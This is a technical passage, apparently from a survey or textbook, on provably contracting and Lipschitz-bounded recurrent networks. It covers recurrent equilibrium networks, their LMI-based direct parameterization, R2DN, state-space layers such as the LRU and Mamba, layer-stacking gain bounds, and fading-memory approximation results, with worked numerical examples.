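The only nonlinear step is the one from Δv to Δw. The proof uses a single fact about it, the slope inequality Δwᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ) ≥ 0. Multiply the inequality for neuron i by 2λᵢ, where λᵢ is any positive number, and add over all neurons. With Λ = diag(λ₁, …, λ_q), the result is

Γ = 2 ΔwᵀΛ(Δv − Δw) ≥ 0.

This is called an incremental quadratic constraint, and the numbers λᵢ are its multipliers. Substituting for Δv turns it into

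Γ = 2 ΔwᵀΛC₁Δx − ΔwᵀWΔw,  with W = 2Λ − ΛD₁₁ − D₁₁ᵀΛ.

Now choose a positive definite matrix M as the metric and let V(Δx) = ΔxᵀMΔx be the squared length of the gap. The aim is to show that V(Δx⁺) < V(Δx). It is enough to show that

V(Δx⁺) + Γ < V(Δx)

for every Δx and Δw that are not both zero, because Γ is never negative for gaps that a real pair of copies can produce. The stronger inequality also covers combinations of Δx and Δw that never occur. In return, both sides are quadratic in Δx and Δw, so the question becomes one about a single matrix. Moving everything to one side, Revay and colleagues obtain the condition that

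[M, −C₁ᵀΛ; −ΛC₁, W] − [A, B₁]ᵀ M [A, B₁]

be positive definite. To certify a chosen rate α, replace the M in the top left corner with α²M. The gap then shrinks by a factor of at least α per step in the metric M, and converting back to ordinary distance introduces the factor K as before.

The bottom right block of this matrix is W − B₁ᵀMB₁. If the whole matrix is positive definite, then so are that block and W. The equilibrium equation of a REN that passes the contraction test therefore has exactly one solution, and this doesn't need to be checked separately.

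### Turning the condition into an LMI

For a trained network with fixed weights, the condition is already linear in M and Λ. During training the weights are unknown as well, and the condition contains products such as ΛC₁, ΛD₁₁ and AᵀMA. The remedy is the redundant form that worked for the robust RNN:

E x(t+1) = F x(t) + B w(t) + …,  Λ v(t) = C x(t) + D w(t) + …

Here F = EA, B = EB₁, C = ΛC₁ and D = ΛD₁₁, so dividing out E and Λ recovers the original weights. The network contracts if

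[E + Eᵀ − P, −Cᵀ, Fᵀ; −C, 2Λ − D − Dᵀ, Bᵀ; F, B, P]

is positive definite. The only change from the robust RNN's LMI is that D has joined the middle block.

This LMI implies the earlier condition in two steps. First, eliminating the last block row and column (a Schur complement) shows that

[E + Eᵀ − P, −Cᵀ; −C, 2Λ − D − Dᵀ] − [F, B]ᵀ P⁻¹ [F, B]

is positive definite. Second, E + Eᵀ − P is never larger than EᵀP⁻¹E, by the identity that made the implicit RNN's constraint convex. Putting EᵀP⁻¹E in its place can only help, and the result is exactly the contraction condition with M = EᵀP⁻¹E. The second step loses nothing overall. Given any REN that passes the original condition with some M, set E = P = M. The two expressions are then equal, so the LMI accepts that REN too.

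### Reading the weights off a free matrix

As with stable linear systems, take any square matrix X, here with 2n + q rows, and form the positive definite matrix H = XᵀX + εI. Cut its rows and its columns into groups of n, q and n, and require H to be the LMI matrix. Five of the unknowns follow at once:

F = H₃₁,  B = H₃₂,  P = H₃₃,  C = −H₂₁,  E = (H₁₁ + P + Y − Yᵀ)/2,

where Y is any n × n matrix. (Revay and colleagues give the group sizes as n, n and q, which is a slip, since the middle group has to match the neurons.)

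The last step is to split H₂₂ into 2Λ − D − Dᵀ. For an acyclic REN the split is unique, with Λ equal to half the diagonal of H₂₂ and D equal to the negative of the part of H₂₂ below the diagonal. For a general REN, Λ can be any positive diagonal matrix, with diagonal entries written as exponentials of free parameters, and D = Λ − (H₂₂ + Y₂ − Y₂ᵀ)/2 for any q × q matrix Y₂. The input and output weights and the biases don't affect contraction, so they are free parameters too.

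Replacing P with P/ᾱ² in the formula for E guarantees a contraction rate below a chosen ᾱ. A smaller ᾱ makes E larger, which weakens the influence of the old state on the new one because A = E⁻¹F and B₁ = E⁻¹B.

This parameterization has more free parameters than the network has weights. With 75 states and 150 neurons, a size that Revay and colleagues trained, the matrices A, B₁, C₁ and D₁₁ have 50,625 entries, which the general version computes from about 118,000 free parameters. Forming XᵀX still takes time that grows with the cube of 2n + q, but it requires only one matrix multiplication per training step, whereas the robust RNN computes determinants repeatedly.

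Drawing X at random gives a contracting network that can serve as an echo state network, with its output weights fit by least squares. Random RENs come from a strictly larger set than the spectral-norm and diagonal-metric conditions allow.

### A worked example

Take one state, one neuron and

X = [1, 0, 0; 0, 1, 0; 0.5, 0.5, 1],

with ε so small that it can be ignored.

| entry of H | value | what it determines |
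| --- | --- | --- |
| H₁₁ | 1.25 | E = (1.25 + 1)/2 = 1.125 |
| H₂₁ | 0.25 | C = −0.25 |
| H₂₂ | 1.25 | Λ = 0.625 and D = 0 |
| H₃₁ | 0.5 | F = 0.5 |
| H₃₂ | 0.5 | B = 0.5 |
| H₃₃ | 1 | P = 1 |

Dividing F and B by E gives A = B₁ = 0.444, and dividing C by Λ gives C₁ = −0.4. If the input reaches only the neuron, with weight 1, and the biases are zero, the network is

x(t+1) = 0.444 x(t) + 0.444 φ(−0.4 x(t) + u(t)).

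When φ has slope s, the right-hand side has slope 0.444 − 0.178s with respect to x. Since s is between 0 and 1, this slope is between 0.267 and 0.444, so each step multiplies the gap between two copies by at most 0.444.

The certificate gives the same number. Here M = E²/P = 1.266, and the contraction matrix for a rate α is [1.266α² − 0.25, 0; 0, 1], which has no negative eigenvalue as long as α is at least 0.444. The two numbers need not agree exactly for every X.

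Large entries in X do not stop the network from being contracting. If the last row of X becomes (10, 10, 1), then A = B₁ = 0.196 and C₁ = −1.98, and the slope in x stays between −0.192 and 0.196. Long memory, however, requires X to have a special form. In a one-state REN, A is the inner product of the first and third columns of X divided by the average of their squared lengths, so it approaches 1 only when the two columns are nearly equal.

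### Prescribing a Lipschitz bound or passivity

The same proof can control how the output responds to a change of input. Suppose now that the two copies receive different inputs, and consider the quantity

s = ΔyᵀQΔy + 2 ΔuᵀSΔy + ΔuᵀRΔu,

where the designer chooses the matrices Q, S and R, and Q has no positive eigenvalue. The network satisfies the incremental integral quadratic constraint (IQC) given by Q, S and R if the sum of s over time never falls below −d, where d depends only on the two starting states and is zero when they are equal. "Integral" is a leftover from continuous time, where the sum is an integral. For two copies that start from the same state, some useful choices are:

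| guarantee | Q | S | R | meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lipschitz bound γ | −I/γ | 0 | γI | ‖Δy‖ ≤ γ‖Δu‖ |
| input passivity, margin ν ≥ 0 | 0 | I | −2νI | sum of ΔuᵀΔy ≥ ν‖Δu‖² |
| output passivity, margin ρ > 0 | −2ρI | I | 0 | sum of ΔuᵀΔy ≥ ρ‖Δy‖² |

In physics, a passive machine cannot deliver more energy than it has received and stored. If its input is a force and its output a velocity, their product is power. Roboticists use passivity because a passive controller stays stable in contact with any passive environment, even an unmodelled one. Incremental passivity applies the same idea to the difference between two runs.

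To prove an IQC, we replace the target inequality V(Δx⁺) + Γ < V(Δx) with V(Δx⁺) + Γ < V(Δx) + s. Summing over time cancels the intermediate values of V, so the sum of s is at least minus the initial value of V. When Δu = 0, s is at most zero, so the new inequality still implies contraction.

This too has a direct parameterization. For a Lipschitz bound γ and no direct path from input to output (D₂₂ = 0), the recipe is the same as before except that

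H = XᵀX + εI + (1/γ)(G Gᵀ + K Kᵀ).

G stacks the blocks 0, −ΛD₁₂ and EB₂, which describe how the input enters, and K stacks C₂ᵀ, D₂₁ᵀ and 0, which describe how the output is read. Training adjusts the products ΛD₁₂ and EB₂ directly, so the formula isn't circular. Large input or output weights increase H, which increases E and Λ. Dividing by these makes the network less sensitive.

In the worked example, let the output be y = x. A small, nearly constant change of input can then change the output by 0.606 times as much, so a bound of γ = 0.5 would be false. Applying the new formula with γ = 0.5 and everything else unchanged raises E to 2.125 and Λ to 1.016, and the network becomes

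x(t+1) = 0.235 x(t) + 0.235 φ(−0.246 x(t) + 0.615 u(t)).

Its smallest valid bound lies between 0.176 and 0.189, well under the 0.5 allowed. An arbitrary X can leave the bound this far below the limit, but training can adjust X to bring it closer.

If there is a direct path, D₂₂ must also satisfy a condition. For a Lipschitz bound of γ, its spectral norm must stay below γ. Revay and colleagues enforce this with the Cayley transform, a smooth map whose one-dimensional form, (1 − m)/(1 + m), sends the positive numbers to the interval from −1 to 1. For passivity, the matrix inequality is strict, which forces D₂₂ + D₂₂ᵀ to be positive definite, so a passive REN needs at least a small direct path. To limit sensitivity only at certain frequencies, a designer can place stable linear filters before and after the network and bound the filtered signals.

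The construction had an earlier test on networks without any state. The 2020 paper on equilibrium layers writes the weights as

D₁₁ = I − Ψ(VᵀV + εI + S),

with Ψ a positive diagonal matrix, V any matrix and S any matrix with Sᵀ = −S. Further terms like those above enforce a Lipschitz bound. Revay and colleagues trained such layers to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, and then searched for small changes to the images that would alter the output as much as possible.

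| equilibrium network | largest sensitivity found | test error | error, attacks up to size 5 | error, attacks up to size 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| unconstrained | 239 | 2.08% | 48.75% | 77.9% |
| γ = 5 | 2.91 | 1.81% | 46.4% | 95.4% |
| γ = 1 | 0.865 | 2.36% | 19.4% | 85.5% |
| γ = 0.2 | 0.184 | 7.41% | 14.4% | 42.6% |

At γ = 1, the network is hundreds of times less sensitive than the unconstrained one and barely less accurate. But a bound on sensitivity does not guarantee correct answers under attack. This network did worse than the unconstrained one against the larger attacks, where only much tighter bounds gave an advantage. The attacks used a single gradient step, which can miss weaknesses that a longer search would find, so the worst-case error rates are at least as high as those measured.

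Imposing the bound did not slow training. Each pass through the data took 14.8 seconds, compared with 16.1 for the unconstrained network. An earlier method, which imposed a similar bound by constrained optimization, had made training almost 50 times slower. On photographs of house numbers, a convolutional version with γ = 2 had about a tenth of the measured sensitivity of an equilibrium network without a prescribed bound, but its error was higher, at 22.75% compared with 19.5%.

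### Why every contracting REN has some Lipschitz bound

A REN trained only to contract also has a finite Lipschitz bound. When D₂₂ = 0, γ is a Lipschitz bound if H − (1/γ)(G Gᵀ + K Kᵀ) is positive definite. H is itself positive definite, and the subtracted term shrinks toward zero as γ grows, so the condition is met once γ is large enough. The same argument holds when D₂₂ is nonzero.

Contraction alone does not guarantee this, as the update x(t)/2 + u(t)² showed. A REN avoids the problem because its input enters only through linear maps and activations whose slope never exceeds 1.

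The theorem doesn't limit how large γ may be, and a REN that forgets slowly can still be very sensitive. For a trained network with fixed weights, solving a convex problem gives the smallest γ that this kind of proof can certify, but this takes a lot of computation for large networks.

### Which models are special cases

Setting D₁₁ to zero recovers the robust RNN and every model it contains, including all stable linear systems. Without the state, the model reduces to a feedforward, residual or equilibrium network.

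RENs also include models that connect linear systems and memoryless nonlinear functions in a chain. In a Wiener model the linear system comes first, so B₁ = 0 and the neurons never affect the state. In a Hammerstein model the nonlinearity comes first, so C₁ = 0 and the state never affects the neurons. These one-way chains pass the contraction test whenever their parts do. For example, when B₁ = 0, multiplying M by a large enough number ensures that the terms linking the state to the neurons don't make the test fail. A special case of the Wiener model stores the last few inputs in a shift register and applies a neural network to them.

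RENs include all previously known sets of contracting recurrent neural networks without gates. The claim in the REN paper's abstract covers "all previously-known sets of contracting recurrent neural networks", but the stable LSTMs of Miller and Hardt multiply one signal by another, which a REN with ordinary activations can only approximate.

### Where the proof is too cautious

Some contracting RENs fail the test. One reason is that the metric M is the same at every state. Consider the network

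x(t+1) = −2 max(0, x(t)) − max(0, u(t)).

After one step the state is never positive, so from the second step on it depends only on the input, and any two copies coincide. The network is therefore contracting for every input. But the distance between two copies that start at 1 and 2 doubles in the first step. With a single state, every constant metric is ordinary distance multiplied by a number, so the distance doubles for every choice of M. Under a metric that weighted distances among positive states three times as heavily as distances among negative ones, the gap would shrink to two thirds of its initial size. Manchester and colleagues note that related methods use metrics that vary with the state, but RENs do not.

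The proof also uses only the range of the neurons' slopes. It gives each neuron its own multiplier and treats the slopes as unrelated. For example, the network x(t+1) = 3 tanh(x(t)) − 3 tanh(x(t)) is always at zero after one step, but it fails the test as a REN with two neurons. This is because the proof does not rule out the first neuron having slope 1 while the second has slope 0, which would triple the gap.

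To prove that signals stay bounded, control theorists have richer multipliers that exploit the fact that all neurons share one activation function, but these multipliers are not valid here. Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues claimed in 2019 that they were valid for Lipschitz bounds, and Patricia Pauli and colleagues found a counterexample. The 2020 paper on equilibrium layers explains that even when neurons share an activation function, the changes in their outputs are not the same function of the changes in their inputs. For example, if the inputs of two tanh neurons both rise by 1, one from 0 and the other from 5, the first output rises by 0.76 and the second by less than 0.0001.

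These limits apply to individual weight settings. A REN that fails the test may behave exactly like another REN, perhaps a larger one, that passes. For example, the duplicate-neuron network behaves the same as x(t+1) = 0, which passes trivially.

### Removing states after training

A REN that trains well may still be too large for the device that has to run it. Carelessly reducing the number of states can destroy the stability guarantee, even in a linear system. For example, the update x ↦ Ax with A = [0.5, 2; 0, 0] is stable. Suppose we keep only states of the form (z, z), and after each step replace the new state with the nearest point of that form in Euclidean distance. The state (1, 1) goes to (2.5, 0), whose nearest point is (1.25, 1.25), so the reduced system's state grows by a quarter at every step.

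Measuring "nearest" in the metric used to prove the original system contracting fixes this. For this A, that metric is M = diag(1, 16). The nearest point to (2.5, 0) is then about (0.147, 0.147), and the reduced system decays rapidly.

Shakib (2025), in *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation*, proves that this works for any REN. Choose a matrix V with n rows, fewer columns and full rank, and let a smaller state z stand for the full state Vz. The reduced update is

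z(t+1) = (VᵀMV)⁻¹VᵀM (A V z(t) + B₁ w(t) + B₂ u(t) + b_x),

with C₁V and C₂V in place of C₁ and C₂. Moving two points to their nearest counterparts in the metric M never increases the M-distance between them, so the original proof still holds. The reduced network keeps the certified rate and the same Q, S and R, whatever V is and however few states remain. Training has already produced M, so no new matrix inequality has to be solved.

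V does affect accuracy. Shakib's algorithm chooses V so that the linear part of the small network matches the linear part of the large one at selected frequencies, then uses the eigenvalues of the result to update those frequencies, and repeats. The algorithm is not guaranteed to converge, but the small network satisfies its certificate at every round, so the certificate still holds if the algorithm is stopped early.

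The test case was a randomly generated REN with 100 states, 100 neurons and a certified bound of γ = 2. Shakib reduced it to sizes between 1 and 50 states, running the algorithm from ten random starting points for each size. With 10 states, the output error on a white-noise input was less than a tenth the size of the output. The average error was typically a few percent across sizes, though it did not fall steadily as the number of states rose. The measured sensitivity stayed below 2 and close to that of the full network.

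A network trained on real data might be harder to shrink than a random one, and there is no bound on how far the reduced network's output can differ from the original's. The method also doesn't reduce the number of neurons. Cutting 100 states to 10 reduces the total number of entries in A, B₁, C₁ and D₁₁ from 40,000 to 12,100, but D₁₁, which holds the weights of the equilibrium layer, keeps all 10,000 of its entries.

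## Stable designs without an equation to solve at each step

The matrix D₁₁, which Shakib's reduction leaves at full size, also makes RENs slow. A general REN needs an iterative solver at every time step, and even an acyclic one has to compute its neurons one after another. With 150 neurons, a sequence of 1,000 steps takes 150,000 consecutive neuron computations. Graphics processors (GPUs) get their speed from doing thousands of operations at once, so most of their capacity goes unused here. Training adds a second sequential pass, because computing the gradient requires solving a similar equation from the last neuron back to the first.

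D₁₁ is also large, with k² entries for k neurons, or about half that many in an acyclic REN. If the same neurons form L ordinary layers of k/L neurons each, there are only about k²/L weights between layers. For 150 neurons in three layers, that is about 7,500 weights, compared with 22,500 entries in a full D₁₁.

### The robust recurrent deep network

Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025), in *R2DN*, set D₁₁ to zero. On its own this would leave only a single layer of neurons, so they also replace the activation function with a whole feedforward network φ_g. The result is the robust recurrent deep network (R2DN):

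x(t+1) = A x(t) + B₁ w(t) + B₂ u(t) + b_x,

v(t) = C₁ x(t) + D₁₂ u(t) + b_v,  w(t) = φ_g(v(t)),

y(t) = C₂ x(t) + D₂₁ w(t) + D₂₂ u(t) + b_y.

Since v depends only on the current state and input, one pass through φ_g gives w without solving an equation. The design requires φ_g to be 1-Lipschitz and the linear system to have a gain below 1 from w to v.

To see why these suffice, run two copies on the same input. The gaps obey Δx⁺ = AΔx + B₁Δw and Δv = C₁Δx. A stable linear system has gain below 1 exactly when some positive definite M, with V(Δx) = ΔxᵀMΔx, gives

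V(Δx⁺) + |Δv|² < V(Δx) + |Δw|²

for every Δx and Δw that are not both zero. Because φ_g is 1-Lipschitz,

|Δw|² ≤ |Δv|².

Adding the two inequalities cancels the terms in Δv and Δw and leaves V(Δx⁺) < V(Δx). The first inequality is strict and both of its sides are quadratic, so V shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step and the network is contracting. Control theorists call this a small-gain argument.

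The direct parameterization follows the REN recipe with a smaller matrix. Choose any X with 2n rows and columns, any n × n matrix Y, any C₁ and any n × q matrix B, where q is now the length of v and w. Form

H = XᵀX + εI + [C₁ᵀC₁, 0; 0, BBᵀ],

cut it into four n × n blocks, and set E = (H₁₁ + H₂₂ + Y − Yᵀ)/2, A = E⁻¹H₂₁ and B₁ = E⁻¹B. The other weights of the linear system are free. In a REN, H has 2n + q rows, so every added neuron enlarges it. Here it has 2n rows however large φ_g becomes.

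For example, take one state, X = [1, 0.5; 0, 1] and C₁ = B = 1. Then H = [2, 0.5; 0.5, 2.25] and E = 2.125, and if the input reaches only φ_g, with weight 1, the network is

x(t+1) = 0.235 x(t) + 0.471 φ_g(x(t) + u(t)).

The slope of φ_g lies between −1 and 1, so the slope in x lies between −0.235 and 0.706. Raising C₁ and B to 10 also raises E to about 101, and the slope in x then lies between −0.984 and 0.994. Stronger connections can bring the slope in x close to −1 or 1 but cannot push it past either value.

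For a Lipschitz bound γ, the linear system must satisfy the same inequality with |Δy|²/γ added on the left and γ|Δu|² on the right. Barbara and colleagues construct such systems only for D₂₂ = 0. The input can still affect the output within the same step through φ_g, but they warn that the restriction may make the model less expressive when γ is small.

If φ_g is an ordinary multilayer network, the R2DN is a REN with a layered D₁₁. The REN construction can't impose that structure, because it extracts D₁₁ from a dense matrix. An R2DN can also use convolutions or any other 1-Lipschitz design, including 1-Lipschitz attention layers, which no equilibrium layer can represent.

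The number of parameters still grows with the square of the number of states, because of XᵀX. Barbara and colleagues suggest using a low-rank matrix plus a diagonal one, or many small linear systems side by side, but leave both for later work. Their experiments used the dense version, and R2DNs ran much faster than acyclic RENs at mostly similar accuracy.

### Building a 1-Lipschitz network

A chain of 1-Lipschitz functions is itself 1-Lipschitz. The simplest recipe therefore alternates standard activations with matrices whose spectral norm is at most 1. The Cayley transform, which RENs use for D₂₂, produces such matrices. Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSM*, use the form

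G = (I + Z)⁻¹(I − Z),  Z = K − Kᵀ + FFᵀ,

where K and F are any square matrices. For every vector s, |(I + Z)s|² exceeds |(I − Z)s|² by 4sᵀZs = 4|Fᵀs|², which is never negative. Since G sends (I + Z)s to (I − Z)s, it never lengthens a vector. With F = 0 it preserves every length exactly.

Bounding each matrix separately is wasteful, because it ignores the activations between them. *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (2023) introduces the sandwich layer, which places the activation between two matrices and bounds all three together:

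h ↦ √2 RᵀΨ φ(√2 Ψ⁻¹S h + b).

Ψ is a positive diagonal matrix, and a Cayley transform supplies R and S with RRᵀ + SSᵀ = I. The proof assumes that the slopes of φ, collected in a diagonal matrix J, lie between 0 and 1. The factors of Ψ cancel, so an input change Δh changes the output by 2RᵀJSΔh. If N = [R, S], the eigenvalues of NᵀJN lie between 0 and 1, so NᵀJN − I/2 has norm at most 1/2. RᵀJS is an off-diagonal block of that matrix, so its norm is also at most 1/2. Therefore 2RᵀJS has norm at most 1, and the layer is 1-Lipschitz.

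A layer with two ReLU neurons shows the advantage. With R = (1, 1)/√2, S = (1, −1)/√2, Ψ = I and no bias, the layer computes max(0, h) + max(0, −h) = |h|, which is 1-Lipschitz. Its weight matrices, (1, 1) and (1, −1), each have norm √2, so multiplying the norms would give a bound of 2. A designer relying on that bound would have to halve the layer's output to guarantee that it is 1-Lipschitz.

If the activation is the identity, the layer reduces to the matrix 2RᵀS, and every matrix of norm at most 1 has this form. Barbara and colleagues built φ_g from sandwich layers in their experiments.

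### What the small-gain test gives up

Barbara and colleagues argue that requiring a gain below 1 from the linear system and a Lipschitz bound of 1 from the network is less strict than it looks, because training chooses both parts. For example, a linear system with gain 2 in a loop with a 0.4-Lipschitz network is contracting, since 2 × 0.4 is below 1, but the linear system doesn't meet the requirement. Multiplying v by 0.45 where it leaves the linear system and dividing it by 0.45 where it enters the network doesn't change the loop's behavior. The gain is then 0.9 and the network is 0.89-Lipschitz, so both parts meet the requirement. Control engineers often search for matrices that rescale v and w in this way. In an R2DN, these matrices can be part of the trained weights.

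The argument can be made exact for RENs. A ReLU neuron computes max(0, z) = (z + |z|)/2. Moving the linear half into the linear system leaves |z|, a 1-Lipschitz function whose slopes between pairs of points cover the whole range from −1 to 1.

The same step works for an entire equilibrium layer. Let z = C₁x + D₁₂u + b_v, and let Λ and W = 2Λ − ΛD₁₁ − D₁₁ᵀΛ be the matrices from the REN's contraction proof. With v′ = W^(−1/2)Λz and w′ = W^(1/2)w − v′, the Γ in that proof equals |Δv′|² − |Δw′|². Γ is never negative, so the map from v′ to w′ is 1-Lipschitz. The REN's inequality V(Δx⁺) + Γ < V(Δx) then becomes the gain condition on the linear part, with the same metric.

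Every REN that passes its own test is therefore an R2DN for some choice of φ_g, so the small-gain test excludes none of these RENs. The family of networks used for φ_g can still be a limitation, because a few feedforward layers may only approximate the reshaped equilibrium layer.

### State-space layers and the exponential map

An R2DN still has to go through a sequence one step at a time, since each state is a nonlinear function of the one before. RENs have the same limitation, which Zakwan, Massai and colleagues (2026), in *Free Parametrization of L2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control*, give as a reason to use state-space layers instead. These keep the recurrence linear,

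h(t) = A h(t−1) + B u(t),

and apply nonlinear functions only to the output, on its way to the next layer.

Two linear steps can be merged into one, because applying h ↦ a₁h + b₁ and then h ↦ a₂h + b₂ gives h ↦ a₂a₁h + (a₂b₁ + b₂), which has the same form. A GPU can merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on. The number of rounds in this method, called a parallel scan, grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. The scan is efficient when A is diagonal, because multiplying two diagonal matrices takes one multiplication per state. The diagonal entries are complex numbers, which allows the states to oscillate.

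A diagonal linear recurrence contracts exactly when every diagonal entry λ lies inside the unit circle. The Linear Recurrent Unit (LRU), which Antonio Orvieto and colleagues introduced in 2023, guarantees this by setting

λ = exp(−exp(μ) + i·exp(θ)),

where μ and θ are any real numbers. The size of λ is exp(−exp(μ)), which is always between 0 and 1, and exp(θ) is the angle by which the state rotates at each step. The ordinary distance between two copies never grows, so K = 1. The table gives the resulting memory, and also the gain of the recurrence h(t) = λh(t−1) + u(t), which is 1/(1 − |λ|).

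| μ | size of λ | steps for a gap to halve | gain from u to h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.368 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| −2 | 0.873 | 5.1 | 7.9 |
| −4 | 0.982 | 38 | 55 |
| −6 | 0.998 | 280 | 404 |

Lowering μ by 1 makes the memory e times longer, so training can reach very long memories with moderate parameter values.

### Mamba's update as a weighted average

In the layers above, λ is the same at every step. Mamba, a state-space model designed for language and other long sequences, computes part of its recurrence from the input. At each step it chooses a timescale τ(t) > 0 and an input weight B(t). Each of its scalar states follows the differential equation dh/ds = −λh + B(t)u(t), where λ is now a fixed positive decay rate. Holding the input constant for a time τ(t), a method called the exact zero-order hold, and solving the equation gives

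h(t) = e^(−λτ(t)) h(t−1) + (1 − e^(−λτ(t))) B(t)u(t)/λ.

With a(t) = e^(−λτ(t)) and c(t) = B(t)u(t)/λ, this is

h(t) = a(t) h(t−1) + (1 − a(t)) c(t),  0 < a(t) < 1.

*A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models* (Humphries and Midgley, 2026) starts from an update in which each new state is a weighted average of the old state and a target c(t). As in a GRU, the averaging keeps the state bounded as long as the targets are bounded.

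When two copies of the layer receive the same input, each step multiplies the gap between them by the same a(t). The gap always shrinks, but there may not be a single rate below 1 that holds for every input, because a(t) approaches 1 as τ(t) approaches 0. For example, if λ = 1 and τ(t) takes the values 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the gap never falls below 19% of its original size.

Contraction at a fixed rate therefore requires a positive lower limit on τ. Mamba computes τ with the softplus function, log(1 + eᶻ), which is positive but can be arbitrarily small. If z is bounded, τ has a positive lower limit, but that limit may be too small to be useful. For one small trained model, Humphries and Midgley could certify a limit of only about 10⁻²¹, at which the gap between two runs' states would take on the order of 10²¹ steps to halve. They trained a second model with τ constrained to between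 0.001 and 0.1. Its slowest decay rate was 0.912, so even at the smallest τ, the gap halves within about 760 steps when the layer receives the same inputs in both runs.

Mamba's released code keeps a(t) but replaces the input term with τ(t)B(t)u(t). The update is still a weighted average, but with the target multiplied by x/(1 − e^(−x)), where x = λτ(t). This factor grows with x, from 1.05 at x = 0.1 to about 10 at x = 10, so bounding the state now also requires an upper limit on τ. The gap between copies with the same input shrinks exactly as before. The weighted-average argument doesn't apply to Mamba-3, a later version, because its multipliers are complex.

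A change of input is harder to analyse in Mamba than in an LRU, because it also changes a(t), which multiplies the state. Humphries and Midgley's main theorem bounds the effect of such changes at every sequence length.

### From stable layers to a bound on the whole stack

Keeping every λ inside the unit circle does not limit a layer's gain, and gains multiply when layers are connected in series. Three copies of the recurrence with μ = −4, connected directly in series, have a gain of about 167,000. Zakwan and colleagues note that stable recurrent units do not by themselves make a feedback loop stable. The small-gain theorem requires a bound on the gain of the entire controller.

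Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate (2025), in *L2RU*, prescribe that number in advance. Their model passes its input through an encoder matrix, then r layers, then a decoder matrix. Layer i computes

y_i = μ_i(g_i(y_{i−1})) + y_{i−1},

where g_i is a linear system with gain at most γ_i, and μ_i is now a nonlinear function with μ_i(0) = 0 and Lipschitz bound ζ_i. The added y_{i−1} is a skip connection. Each layer therefore has gain at most γ_iζ_i + 1, and the stack has gain at most the product of these numbers and the norms of the encoder and decoder. The L2RU rescales the decoder so that this product equals the prescribed γ. With three layers and γ_iζ_i = 3 in each, the layers contribute 4³ = 64, so for γ = 1 the norms of the encoder and decoder must multiply to 1/64. The γ_i and ζ_i can change freely during training, because the decoder compensates.

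Massai and colleagues define the bound γ by comparing the size of the output with that of the input. Since the g_i are linear and the μ_i are Lipschitz, the same calculation applies to the difference between two runs, so γ is also a Lipschitz bound.

The construction needs linear systems with known gains, and Massai and colleagues give two ways to generate them. Both use the same inequality as R2DNs, with γ_i² multiplying the input term. The first can represent almost every system that has a gain of at most γ_i and equal numbers of inputs, states and outputs, but its matrix A is dense, so it has to run step by step. The second keeps the LRU's diagonal A and exponential map, and shrinks B and C until a sufficient condition for the gain holds. It can use a parallel scan, but it cannot represent some systems that satisfy the bound.

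The second method was less accurate when Massai and colleagues trained both to imitate a linear system with a gain of 3. With a gain limit moderately above 3, the dense version recovered the true gain. The diagonal version stayed well below 3 even under looser limits, and its errors were larger throughout. The dense version had some trouble when the limit was exactly 3, because its formulas become numerically sensitive near the edge of the permitted set.

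Multiplying layer bounds can also overstate the gain of the stack. Suppose one layer doubles its first channel and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has gain 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every signal unchanged. Yoshino and colleagues avoid this overestimate by passing a metric from layer to layer. Each layer's output difference, measured in a metric Q_i, is no larger than its input difference measured in Q_{i−1}. With γ²I as the first metric and I as the last, these inequalities together bound the stack's gain by γ. In the example, Q₁ = diag(1/4, 4) gives the correct bound of 1.

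LipSSM builds all its metrics and weights from unconstrained parameters through Cayley transforms. When Yoshino and colleagues searched over inputs and weights together for the most sensitive network, they came within 0.4% of the prescribed bound at every depth up to eight layers. The bound is therefore nearly attainable for suitable weights, though a network trained on data may fall far below it. The metrics weight channels but not frequencies, so some looseness remains. For example, layers that compute u(t) + u(t−1) and u(t) − u(t−1) each have gain 2. In sequence they compute u(t) − u(t−2), which also has gain 2, but on a single channel, chaining the metrics still gives a bound of 4.

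## Proofs of what contracting networks can represent

All the designs described so far exclude networks that fail to contract. For bounded inputs, contracting networks can still approximate every input-output map whose dependence on old inputs fades over time, and no others. The proofs go back to circuit theory in the 1980s, and they establish much less about how large the network has to be.

### Fading memory

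A filter is a map from input sequences to output sequences whose output depends only on present and past inputs, by a rule that does not change over time. It has fading memory if two inputs that were close in the recent past give outputs that are close now, even if the inputs were very different long ago. Boyd and Chua (1985), in *Fading Memory and the Problem of Approximating Nonlinear Operators with Volterra Series*, made this precise with a distance that discounts the past. Choose weights w(0) ≥ w(1) ≥ …, all positive and at most 1, that fall to zero. The distance between two input histories u and v is

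‖u − v‖_w = the supremum over k ≥ 0 of w(k) · |u(t−k) − v(t−k)|.

Fading memory means that the present output is a continuous function of the input history under this distance. For every history u and every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that any history v within δ of u gives an output within ε of the output for u.

Ordinary continuity, without the discount, is not enough. A peak detector, which outputs the largest input received so far, is continuous because changing every input by at most 0.01 changes its output by at most 0.01. But a single pulse of height 1 permanently raises its output from 0 to 1. A filter with fading memory would eventually return to the value it had before the pulse, so its output must differ from the peak detector's by at least 0.5 either before the pulse or long after it. Boyd and Chua note in a companion paper, *Volterra Series for Nonlinear Circuits* (1985), that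 the fading-memory class is very wide but excludes circuits with "truly nonlinear behavior".

For linear filters, Boyd and Chua prove that fading memory is equivalent to having the form y(t) = Σ h(k)u(t−k) with a finite sum of |h(k)|. For example, h(k) = 1/(k+1)² meets this condition, but h(k) = 1/(k+1) does not. Since 1/(k+1)² decays more slowly than any exponential, fading memory does not imply any particular rate of decay. Grigoryeva and Ortega (2018), in *Echo state networks are universal*, prove that for bounded inputs, a filter that has fading memory under one weighting has it under every other.

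### Contraction gives fading memory

Run a contracting network on two input histories u and v, with α the factor by which each step shrinks state gaps and L the earlier limit on how strongly the input enters. The two states are now at most

L · (|Δu(t)| + α|Δu(t−1)| + α²|Δu(t−2)| + …)

apart, where Δu = u − v. Take w(k) = λᵏ with λ between α and 1. Then |Δu(t−k)| is at most ‖u − v‖_w/λᵏ, and the series sums to at most ‖u − v‖_w · L/(1 − α/λ), a bound that Singh and colleagues write out. The state is therefore continuous in the weighted distance, and so is any output that depends continuously on the state.

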